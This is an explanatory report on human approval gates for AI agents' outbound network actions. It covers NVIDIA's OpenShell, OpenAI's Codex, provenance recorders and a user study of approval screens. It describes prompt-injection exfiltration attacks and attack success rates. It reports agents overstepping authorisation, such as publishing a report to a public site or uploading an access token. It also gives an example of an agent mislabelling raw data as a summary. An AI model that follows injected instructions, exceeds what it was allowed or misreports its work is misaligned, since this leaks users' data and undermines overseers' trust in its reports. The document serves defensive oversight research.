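# Human approval of AI agents' outbound actions: how much the agent's recent tool calls help the approver

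## What is a supervised egress policy, and what is it meant to stop?

A supervised egress policy is a set of rules for what an AI agent may send out of its own environment. "Egress" is the network engineer's word for outgoing traffic. The policy allows each request, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. The term is descriptive, and vendors speak of network policies, approval flows or permission prompts. OpenAI (2026) uses such a policy for its own coding agents. It allows expected destinations, blocks those the company does not want its agents to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI's published sample settings block the text-sharing site pastebin.com.

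An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. The model produces only text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is one instruction to a program, with its arguments, such as "read this file" or "send this message to this address". Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context (the running text it works from), and the model then writes its next call. Most steps stay inside the agent's environment, which may be a folder on a laptop or a machine in a data centre. An outbound action is a tool call or network request that sends something outside that environment, such as an email, an upload, or a push of code to a shared repository.

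### Why the gate stands where data leaves

People can repair much of what an agent does wrong inside its environment. In automatic mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code edits files in the project folder without review, because the developer can look over those edits later in version control, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the sender can't undo sending a file, because the recipient has a copy and may have passed it on. The harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also ranks a leak above damage inside the environment. Overwriting a scratch file counts as 0, deleting rows from a production database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10.

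A gate at the boundary can also work without anyone knowing how the agent went wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, count an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect happens, not if the agent merely forms an unsafe plan. On that definition, whoever can block the agent from sending data can prevent a leak.

Some users have set up this arrangement themselves. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the open-source assistant OpenClaw, quotes one who kept a single standing rule, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone. Two others complained about approvals. One kept getting questions about steps they had already authorised, and the other ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the dialog never appeared. These are anecdotes, but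 neither complaint is an objection to a check at the point of sending.

### What leads an agent to send the wrong thing

Anthropic sorts dangerous agent actions by four causes: prompt injection, overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, and a misaligned model.

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence telling the agent to send the user's password to some server. The agent sends the password and then delivers the summary. This can work because the user's request and the page's text are in the same context, and the model has no reliable way to determine which one it should follow.

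Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often such an attack succeeds when conditions favour the attacker. They put a secret directly into the context of an agent running on Qwen2.5, a small open model with seven billion parameters. In every attack, the user sent the same request to summarise a page, which contained planted instructions. A server the researchers controlled recorded any data it received. They ran sixteen variants of the attack thirty times each, and the agent sent data to the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%, which the abstract gives as about 0.89). It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so a user who judged the agent by its answers would have noticed nothing.

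Lan and colleagues measured the 88% rate on one weak model with almost no protective instructions, so it is not an estimate for current products. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the Claude Code and Codex versions available in mid-July 2026. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned and published this comparison, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Still, a result near one in five for a frontier model means that injection remains a cause of bad requests.

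An overeager action is a step the agent takes to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic reports a case at the company in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Nobody had attacked the agent, which was still trying to deliver the report. An automated reviewer, a separate model that checks the agent's actions, refused the step and asked the user what to do. The company's incident log includes similar cases, such as an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

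How common this is depends heavily on what one counts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of work on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for harmless but out-of-scope actions under realistic prompting. That figure covers actions of every kind, most of which presumably send nothing out.

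Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, agents stray when they meet a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions, and that long tasks add to the risk. An egress policy routinely produces the first of these triggers. A refusal alone closes one route but leaves the agent free to look for another, as the failed upload did in Anthropic's case. Anthropic therefore returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction not to work around it, and stops the agent for a human decision after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

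An agent can make an honest mistake, without being overzealous, by misjudging how far an action reaches. For instance, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. An outbound example is pushing code to a public repository that the agent believes is private.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might copy credentials to an outside server for a purpose unrelated to the task. When Anthropic described the automatic mode, it wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. A developer's assessment of its own models is weak evidence, though better evidence is hard to get from traffic alone. Help Net Security also reports that NVIDIA built its safety platform partly in response to reports of agents that escaped test environments and accessed systems without permission. Either an overeager agent or a misaligned one could have caused such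 incidents.

Anthropic points out that blocking the request works against all four. But a human approver first has to recognise the bad request, and the clues differ. When an injected instruction sends data to an unfamiliar server, the destination alone looks wrong. An approver who sees the agent uploading a report to a popular code-sharing site can spot the problem only by knowing that the report was meant for an internal drive.

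### One request on its way through NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a convenient example because its documentation covers most of the steps. NemoClaw is an open-source package that runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, a program that confines agents and controls what they can reach. It has been in alpha, an early test stage, since 16 March 2026. NVIDIA advises against using it in production and warns that its behaviour may change. OpenShell on its own has been more widely adopted, and in December 2026 NVIDIA named CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM and ServiceNow among the firms that had adopted it.

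In the sample request in NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent is updating documentation, and gh, GitHub's command-line program, tries to write a file to a repository's docs folder. Suppose the policy lets gh read from GitHub but has no rule for this write.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes how OpenShell keeps the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only path to the network is through a supervisor. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent's own process, which should keep a diverted agent from editing them. Calls to the language model take a separate, managed route. All other outgoing connections go to a proxy, a program between the sandbox and the network.

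The proxy checks the destination and the calling program, and both must match the same entry in the policy. In the sample rules in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, one entry lets the installer pip reach the Python package index but does not let curl, a general download tool, reach the same address. The proxy can also inspect requests to REST interfaces, a common kind of web service in which each request names a method, such as GET for reading or PUT for writing, and a path. If the policy marks an endpoint as REST, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks the method and path as well, so a policy can let gh read but not write.

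No policy rule matches the write, so the proxy refuses it. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* calls this deny-by-default. The sandbox can reach only listed destinations, and the operator is asked about requests to any others. The question appears in a terminal window on the host machine, outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's current instructions, *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, list the details shown with it. For the sample request, they would read roughly as follows.

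| Field in the prompt | Sample request |
|---|---|
| Host and port | api.github.com, 443 |
| Program that made the request | /usr/bin/gh |
| HTTP method, if available | PUT |
| Path, if available | a file under /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/ |

The words "if available" matter because the proxy decrypts only traffic to endpoints that the policy marks as REST. For an encrypted request to a host that isn't in the policy, the operator would probably see only the host, port and program name, which are also the only three fields that NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) mentions. If so, the operator gets the least detail about new destinations.

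NVIDIA's list has no field for the user's instruction, the agent's earlier steps, or the content of the request. An operator can see that a write to a documentation folder is plausible for this agent, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether anybody asked for the change and what text will go into the file. OpenAI makes a related complaint about traditional security logs, which record that a program attempted a connection but not why.

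The operator then presses one key to approve the pending entry or another to reject it. A third key approves all pending entries after a confirmation. Approving an entry also allows later requests to the same endpoint.

It is less clear what happens to the original request, because NVIDIA has described it in two ways. *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a gateway that holds each connection open until the operator responds. *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (NVIDIA, 2026), which has the same April date, describes the operator approving access before the agent tries again, with the agent getting a network error after a denial. The current instructions refer to a blocked connection and a pending rule, so the second description seems more accurate. A retry is a new request, so its content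 may differ from what the operator saw, whereas a held connection carries the original request.

OpenShell's policy advisor, an optional feature that is off by default, is a full example of the retry version. When it is on, the program that made the refused request receives a structured error listing the host, port, program, method, path and missing rule. The agent uses this to draft a new rule and submits it with a short rationale. In the sample case, the rule allows gh to write under the docs folder of that one repository. A developer reviews the draft from outside the sandbox. If the developer rejects it, the agent receives a comment such as "scope this to docs/ paths only" and can try a narrower draft. If the developer approves it, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox, and the agent can retry the original action once.

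The policy advisor gives the reviewer a rationale, but the agent wrote it. NVIDIA tells developers to approve the structured rule and to treat the rationale as supporting context. That seems right, since an agent influenced by an injected instruction could also write a reasonable-sounding rationale.

### How Codex differs

When OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on a developer's own machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox in which, by default, commands have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read and edit files and run commands there without asking, but it asks for approval when a command needs the network. The approver is therefore asked about a command that has not yet run, whereas in NemoClaw the approver is asked about a connection that a program has already attempted. In the cloud version,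 a setup phase can use the network to install software, and the agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access. Codex removes any stored secrets before the agent phase begins, which leaves less for an attacker to steal.

When a developer turns on network access for local commands, those commands get unrestricted outbound access. Destination rules take effect only if the developer also turns on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. With both on, the allowlist starts empty, so commands can't reach any external destination until the developer adds one. A rule that denies a destination always overrides a rule that allows it.

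By default, NemoClaw's operator decides whether to allow many individual destinations, while Codex's user makes a broader decision about network access in general. Codex provides a supervised egress policy in the full sense only after some configuration, which OpenAI has done for its own engineers.

### Where destination rules run out

Lan and colleagues also tested defences, with thirty runs for each. When the system prompt told the agent never to follow commands from web content, two-thirds of the runs still leaked data. A domain allowlist stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send data in all thirty runs. This is a strong argument for a check outside the model, because such a check works even when the model has been compromised. But the researchers chose an attacker domain that was plainly outside the list, and they warn that real deployments are harder to protect because data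 can also leave through legitimate services.

GitHub, for example, hosts a team's private code alongside public projects and Gists, which are snippets that anyone can post for others to read. Anthropic's log includes an agent that set out to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to post it as a Gist. A rule that trusts all of GitHub would have allowed that command. Anthropic has since given its automated reviewer a check on whether the target of a push is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

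Path rules only partly close this gap. The sample rule above lets gh write under one folder of one repository, but the proxy checks the method and path, not the file's contents. If that repository is public, an agent could write confidential figures into a documentation page without breaking the rule. For endpoints that the policy does not mark as REST, such as the Python package index in NVIDIA's sample policy, the proxy passes data through without inspecting its content at all.

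Tool servers are a separate gap. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server can run on somebody else's machine and open its own connections, so a proxy around the agent can monitor traffic to that server but not where the server sends the data next. Codex's destination rules cover the scripts and programs that its commands start. Calls to apps and MCP tools go through a different check. Codex can ask for approval if a tool is described as having side effects, and always asks if it is described as destructive. This check is weak because it relies on the tool's own description.

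Someone also has to write the policy. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes the policy's author is honest, and that none deals with errors in the policy itself, such as an entry that is too broad. So far, research offers little help with network egress control, which is the subject of only one of the survey's 39 papers.

Lan and colleagues doubt that a person could cover all these gaps by approving every request. They argue that this would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that users typically cannot judge whether a request with a plausible technical purpose is legitimate. They did not test this, and their argument mixes the problem of too many prompts, which wears reviewers down, with the lack of evidence in each prompt. Reducing the number of prompts would not supply the missing evidence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells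 an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows what the agent did several steps earlier could spot the breach.

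## How can the agent's earlier tool calls be attached to a request?

An approver who sees only the request doesn't know what the user asked for, where the data came from, or why the agent chose this destination. Software can provide this information if it records the agent's steps and works out which ones led to the request. It needs the triggering task (the user's instruction, including any restrictions) and the history (the recorded tool calls and results before the request).

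ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow* describes a third-party approval console for OpenShell. For each blocked request, the console shows the chain of parent processes behind the program, a fingerprint of the program file, and up to ten recent requests that hit the same block. A badge marks programs that have made the same request before. An operator can therefore see that a shell started a Python script and that the script has tried to reach this address several times. But ShoreGuard lists neither the user's instruction nor the agent's tool calls, so the operator can't tell whether anybody wanted the upload.

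### A permitted request that breaks the user's rule

In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user lets the agent send the auditor "summary totals only". While reconciling the supplier invoices, the agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions. It then copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send it to the approved auditor. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

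A network gate would probably give the approver even less information. The agent would connect to an email provider, so the prompt would name the provider's server. The auditor's address would be in the body of the request, which NVIDIA's prompt does not show.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from cumulative violations, which the approver can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. They separate the two because they call for different displays. Highlighting the destination is enough to expose a local violation, but it doesn't help in the auditor's case, where the destination is fine.

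Whether a violation is local depends partly on how much the prompt shows. If the approver could open report.csv before deciding, they would see the rows, and the violation would become local. Showing the attachment is an easy improvement, and for a short text file it may be all the approver needs. It doesn't work when the file is very large or encrypted, or when the contents give no clue to their origin. For example, a list of names and salaries looks the same whether the agent took it from a published pay table or a confidential personnel file.

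Hossain and colleagues connect the problem to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, information may flow as long as the flow fits the norms of the setting, so a patient can tell a doctor things that the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a complete norm specifies the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes. Nobody can judge a flow without knowing all five. In the invoice case, the information is about the suppliers, and the user sends it through the agent to the auditor for the purposes of an audit. Only the type of information is wrong, because the file contains rows and the user allowed only totals.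 The theory concerns personal information, so applying it to company accounts is an analogy. Still, it explains why a list of trusted destinations isn't enough, since such a list covers only the recipient.

### Recording what the agent did

Hossain and colleagues start from a trusted recorder, a program outside the agent that logs each tool call and its effects. For the event at step $t$, it stores

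$$e_t = (o_t, \alpha_t, \mathcal{R}_t, \mathcal{E}_t, \rho_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the operation, such as writing a file, and $\alpha_t$ contains the arguments the agent passed. $\mathcal{R}_t$ stands for the resources involved, $\mathcal{E}_t$ for the effects the recorder observed, and $\rho_t$ for references to where the data came from.

The log below shows what the record might contain when the agent asks to send the file. The outline comes from Hossain and colleagues, but the routine steps, figures and most file names are illustrative.

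| Event | Recorded call and effect | Direct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the invoice folder | folder |
| 2 | Read vendor-note.txt, which contains injected instructions | vendor-note.txt |
| 3 | Selected all 1,840 rows of invoices.xlsx | invoices.xlsx |
| 4 | Wrote the selected rows to report.csv | event 3 |
| 5 | Read payments.csv | payments.csv |
| 6 | Matched payments to invoices and found two unpaid | events 3 and 5 |
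| 7 | Added up the rows for each supplier and wrote totals.csv | event 3 |
| 8 | Looked up the auditor's address in the company's contacts | contacts |
| 9 | Opened the auditor's last email | mailbox |
| 10 | Drafted a cover note: "The summary is attached" | event 9 |
| Pending | Send report.csv and the cover note to the auditor | events 4, 8 and 10 |

Event 4 is decisive because that is when the forbidden data entered the file the agent now wants to send. Event 3 shows that the data was raw rows.

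The record of tool calls has to come from outside the agent, because the agent's own account is as unreliable here as its rationale is in OpenShell's policy advisor. In this log, the agent describes the attachment as a summary in its cover note. It also picks the file names, so it could have called the file of raw rows totals.csv. A recorder that logs which rows a tool read and which file it wrote is not affected by the cover note or the file name.

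Even an agent that nobody has diverted is a poor source of information about its earlier tool calls. Wong and Chen (2026) point out that when an agent declares a shell command, that does not prove the corresponding process ran. Their system, ExecWeave, collects both reports from the agent's software and observations from the operating system, and labels each so that a reader can tell claims from observed effects.

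An attacker who can edit the record can also make it useless. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker controls documents and tool responses but can't alter the user's policy, the recorder or the gate. ExecWeave keeps a file of checksums that reveals later changes to its log, but Wong and Chen warn that this gives no real protection if an attacker can write to both the log and the checksums. Most published systems seem not to have addressed the problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works relevant to tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records designed to expose tampering.

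### From a network connection back to a tool call

When Codex asks for approval to run a command, it already has the tool call and can look up the steps before it. NemoClaw's proxy receives only a connection from a program, so other software has to find the tool call that started that program. The agent's log contains the tool call but may not contain everything the command did. The operating system's log contains the process and the connection but no tool calls.

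Matching the two logs by time alone is unsafe. If two agents on the same machine each start a Python script within the same second, and one script connects to an unfamiliar server, the nearest timestamp may belong to the wrong agent. The approver would then read a history unrelated to the request. Wong and Chen argue that such a false match can do more damage than an acknowledged gap, because one agent is blamed for what another did.

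After the agent declares a command, ExecWeave's matcher searches for processes that started within a short window, at most three seconds by default, and whose program name or arguments fit the command. It links the command to a process only if exactly one fits. If several fit, it draws no link, even when one is closer in time. It marks every link as an inference, not as proof of cause.

This caution helps only when the competing processes are in the record. If the real process is missing and a single unrelated process happens to fit, the matcher can link the tool call to that process, as Wong and Chen showed with a constructed case. The portable version of ExecWeave misses some processes because it takes snapshots at intervals. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every half second, it caught none of them and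 missed 17 of 30 processes that lasted about a quarter of a second. The snapshots also added between 62% and 409% to the median running time of test programs that mostly handled files and started other processes. A separate Linux version traces system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) instead, so it can tie file and network activity to particular processes.

A network gate is in a better position than these figures suggest, because even a short-lived upload has to pass through the proxy, which identifies the calling program. The software still has to infer which tool call that program came from.

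Background jobs make it much harder to match a request to the agent's earlier tool calls. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler then starts the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. By then the agent may have exited, and the script does not descend from any process that the agent started.

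An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (2025), monitors the agent from outside using eBPF, a facility for running small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model and tracks system calls. According to Bao and colleagues, *AgentSight* matches messages to system calls by which process started which, how close together in time they occurred and how similar their arguments are. This matching fails for the scheduled script, which runs an hour later under an unrelated parent process.

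AgentLoupe labels the processes, files and network connections that the agent touches. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, a kernel component assigns that exchange a number, which serves as the label. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label too, as does any process that later opens or runs the file. In the scheduled attack, the label passes from the agent to the script and then to the network connection. When Bao and colleagues ran the attack, AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In a second test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

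The labelling added at most 8% to the running time of three Claude Code tasks. That figure isn't comparable with ExecWeave's, partly because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides the time added by monitoring.

Labels can spread too far, however. If every process that opens a labelled file takes on the label and passes it to every file it writes, much of the machine may soon carry it. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. An approval display would have to follow those links. If a user asks the agent to prepare the invoices in one message and to email the auditor in the next, a display limited to the newest label could leave out where the data came from. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections, so the two successful cases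 show only that the method can work.

As Wong and Chen note, local observation covers only the local machine, so none of these methods can observe tool servers elsewhere. Langfuse, a tool for recording what agents do, produces separate records for a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client and server by default. The client can link them by sending an identifier with each call, in a field named _meta. MCP now documents the names to use in that field: traceparent, which identifies the calling step, and tracestate and baggage, which carry further details. But the identifier is useful only if the server's operator logs the server's actions under it and shares the log, and an operator at another company may do neither.

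### Lineage and the three verdicts

Once the recorder has the events, a monitor can work out what went into each file. In the design of Hossain and colleagues, the monitor keeps a state $S_t$, which it updates after each event: $S_t = F(S_{t-1}, e_t)$. The state covers the resources, recipients and permissions so far. It also includes a lineage graph $G_t$, whose links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". Whenever a tool writes a new file, the monitor applies this rule:

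$$\mathcal{L}_t(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}_t(z_i)$$

The new file is $z'$, and $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the inputs that the recorder observed going into it. $\mathcal{L}_t(z)$ is the ancestry of an item $z$, as known at step $t$. The large union sign combines the ancestries of all the inputs, and $\supseteq$ means that the new file's ancestry includes at least all of them.

In the log, the rows the agent selected in event 3 have invoices.xlsx in their ancestry. In event 4, the agent writes report.csv from those rows, so report.csv has invoices.xlsx in its ancestry too. If the agent then renamed the file, compressed it and merged it with another, the result would still trace back to invoices.xlsx.

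The rule is designed to include too much ancestry. It also lists invoices.xlsx as an ancestor of totals.csv, which event 7 computed from the same rows, even though the user agreed to send totals. A check on ancestry alone would therefore flag the permitted file along with the forbidden one. The monitor also has to check whether an event copied the rows, as event 4 did, or added them up, as event 7 did. Hossain and colleagues therefore test a clause such as "summary totals only" against how the agent derived the file.

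Nissenbaum (2019) asks a more general question: whether the norms for low-level data are sufficient for data inferred from it. Here the user answered it by allowing totals but not rows. But if a supplier has only one invoice, the total reveals the amount of that invoice.

It is harder to decide what counts as an input. A tool that copies rows from one file to another has obvious inputs, but a language model doesn't, because everything the agent has read is in its context and could affect whatever it writes next. If the monitor counts the whole context, everything the agent writes after event 3, including the cover note, has raw invoice rows in its ancestry, so lineage no longer helps tell those outputs apart. If the monitor counts only the files that a tool reads directly, an agent can read the rows and retype them in the body of an email, and the email's lineage won't include them. The formula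 refers to "observed inputs", which leaves the choice to whoever builds the recorder.

When the agent proposes an outbound action $a$, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

$$V(P, S_t, a) = \begin{cases} U & \text{if not complete}(G_t, a) \\ B & \text{if violates}(P, \Phi(S_t, a)) \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P$ is the user's policy, which specifies the resources, transformations and recipients the user allows and the outcomes the user prohibits. $\Phi(S_t, a)$ summarizes what the action would cause, given everything that has happened so far. The test "complete" checks whether the lineage graph has enough evidence to judge the action, and "violates" compares the summary with the policy. $U$ means unknown, $B$ means violation and $A$ means allowed.

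For the pending request, the lineage of report.csv is complete. $\Phi$ describes sending a file of raw invoice rows to the auditor, but the policy allows only totals, so the verdict is $B$. If the agent asked to send totals.csv instead, the verdict would be $A$, provided the monitor recognised event 7 as a summation. If the agent had passed the invoices to a remote tool server and received report.csv in return, the record would not show what the server did with the rows, and the verdict would be $U$.

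The separate verdict for missing evidence guards against a common error. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to classify missing evidence either as safe, which lets leaks through, or as a violation, even though nobody observed one. In the version that Hossain and colleagues tested, the gate blocks both $B$ and $U$. They also suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of which evidence is missing.

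Taken literally, the formula tests for completeness first, so a request to send a file to a forbidden recipient gets the verdict "unknown" if the file's lineage has a gap, even though the address alone proves the breach. A gate that blocks both unknown requests and known breaches would stop the request either way, but a person reading the verdict should see the breach as well as the gap.

Someone also has to turn the user's sentence into $P$, and that sentence is often vague. "Summary totals only" leaves unclear whether the agent may list totals by month or name the two unpaid invoices from event 6. Hossain and colleagues say their definitions describe intended behaviour but don't guarantee it. They list ambiguous policies, unfamiliar tools and unobserved side effects as cases the definitions don't cover.

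### Which part of the history to show

A recorder may hold hundreds of events by the time a request comes up, so the designer of the prompt has to choose which ones to include. Three ways of choosing give very different results on the invoice log.

| Selection | Events shown | Does it include event 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Last three calls | 8, 9, 10 | No |
| Full log | 1 to 10 | Yes, among nine others |
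| Lineage of report.csv | 3, 4 | Yes |

The last few calls are the easiest to supply, since the software needs only a list in time order. They help when the decisive step comes just before the request, as when an agent reads a password file and immediately tries to upload it. In this case they do harm, because the approver sees the agent look up the right address, consult the auditor's last email and write a polite note about a summary, which makes the request look more legitimate than it would with no history. The list would have to include the last seven calls to reach event 4. No fixed number is safe, because workflows vary in length and a diverted agent can make harmless calls until the decisive one is no longer on the list.

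The full log can't lose event 4 in this way. But the approver has to notice that the file in event 4 is the one now awaiting approval to be sent, that its contents came from event 3, and that the user ruled this out. With ten events, this takes about a minute. In a long coding session, the same connection could be hard to spot among hundreds of file reads and test runs.

Selecting by lineage leaves the right two events. Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen based on this selection, and compared it with a full log in a user study. The screen quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the record. A short statement directly above the buttons says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The approver can open the events behind the statement. The screen does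 not show the monitor's verdict, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

The file's lineage leaves out event 2, the vendor's note. None of the note's text went into report.csv, but the note is why the agent copied the rows. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish execution that influences an outcome from evidence that supports a conclusion, and they point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. An approver can decide about this email without event 2, but needs it to decide whether the agent should continue, because the same note may have affected other files.

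To show why the agent chose this destination, the monitor would also have to trace the address, because the file's lineage covers only the attachment. In the log, the address came from the company's contacts (event 8), which is reassuring. If it had come from the vendor's note, the approver would have good reason to suspect an injection, even if the address looked ordinary.

Lineage also depends more on the recorder than a plain log does. If the recorder missed event 4, a display of the file's lineage would be almost empty, and an approver might take that to mean nothing was wrong. The full log would still show event 3, which the approver could question. A lineage display therefore has to mark its gaps, as Hossain and colleagues require of theirs.

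The user's instruction has to appear next to whichever earlier tool calls the designer chooses to show. Events 3 and 4, selecting invoice rows and writing them to a file, are normal work for an agent that reconciles invoices. They look alarming only when the approver can also see that the instruction said "summary totals only".

### What the history exposes

An approver who opens event 3 may see 1,840 invoice rows. This is harmless if the approver is the user who supplied them, but in a company the approver may be a security operator or an outside contractor who should not know what each supplier charges. Under contextual integrity, showing someone the history is itself a flow of information, and it can be as inappropriate as the flow under review.

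Wong and Chen warn that a full recording can contain prompts, source code, secrets, tool outputs, file contents and the model's responses. AgentLoupe captures the agent's traffic with the model before encryption, so whatever the agent sends to the model can end up in the record. It then passes the assembled trace to a language model for risk analysis, which exposes any sensitive material in the trace to another recipient.

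A recorder can reduce the exposure by storing descriptions separately from contents. ExecWeave's connectors for agent frameworks store only descriptive data by default. If its settings allow contents to be stored, ExecWeave can keep them in a separate store, with only a reference in the log. For the invoice request, the description "1,840 rows copied from invoices.xlsx to report.csv" is enough for the approver to see the breach without seeing the rows.

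An approver can't decide every case from descriptions alone. If the user has allowed the agent to summarise a confidential memo but not to quote it, someone entitled to see the memo has to read both it and the outgoing text. Descriptions can also reveal secrets. An operator who reads that the agent opened a file named redundancies-march.xlsx can guess that redundancies are being discussed without opening the file. Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the open problems for agent records.

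## Do people decide better when they see the agent's earlier tool calls?

The most direct test is a user study by Hossain and colleagues. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the exact request, the user's restriction and a log of the agent's steps. The extra evidence probably helps, but the study was small, and we can't tell from its design how much of the improvement came from the log.

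Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. They don't mention randomising the assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, for 960 decisions overall. Half the requests were legitimate and half were malicious. A third of the unsafe requests were local violations, and the rest were cumulative violations. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps.

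The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. A second added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The last, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, presented the same facts as the log but arranged them around what the action would cause. The workload column shows scores from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which a higher score means a more demanding task.

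| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Approvals of legitimate requests fell too, by about six points from the top of the table to the bottom. This matters because a screen that made people refuse everything would have a perfect unsafe approval rate. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to tell good requests from bad ones from a general readiness to refuse. It measures the ability as

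$$d' = z(\text{share of unsafe requests refused}) - z(\text{share of legitimate requests refused})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the totals in the table, $d'$ is about 1.26 with the short description, 1.60 with the full log and 1.77 with the ledger. So reviewers with more evidence did get better at telling the requests apart.

The volunteers who saw the full log were also more cautious. If those with the short description had refused legitimate requests as often, with no change in their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, they would have approved about 46% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%. On this estimate, caution accounts for roughly 9 of the 22.5 percentage points between the two screens, and better judgement for the other 13. The split is rough because it depends on very few refusals of legitimate requests, 10 in one group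 and 15 in the other.

### What the log added

Hossain and colleagues publish an interval only for the comparison between the log and the ledger. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 10 to 35 points for the drop from the short description to the full log, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because each volunteer judged six of the unsafe requests.

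But many products already show the exact arguments, so for them that screen is the fair baseline. Adding the restriction and the log to it lowered unsafe approvals by 10.8 points. By the same rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a 1-point rise to a 23-point drop. The case for adding history to a reasonably detailed prompt is therefore weaker than the headline difference suggests.

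The evidence is weaker still because the screen that added the log also added the user's restriction. Volunteers with the two simpler screens did not know what the user had forbidden. In the invoice example, nothing on their screens would have hinted that the user wanted to send only totals. With the restriction alone, volunteers might have caught many of the local violations, but they should need the log as well to catch the cumulative ones. Hossain and colleagues didn't include a screen with the restriction but no log, which would have separated the two effects.

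How much this matters depends on who approves. A user who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may still remember it, in which case repeating it adds little. A security operator has probably never seen the instruction. The volunteers were in the operator's position, because they judged tasks they hadn't set. For a user who approves their own agent's requests, the study may overstate the benefit of showing the restriction and may provide little evidence about the benefit of showing the log.

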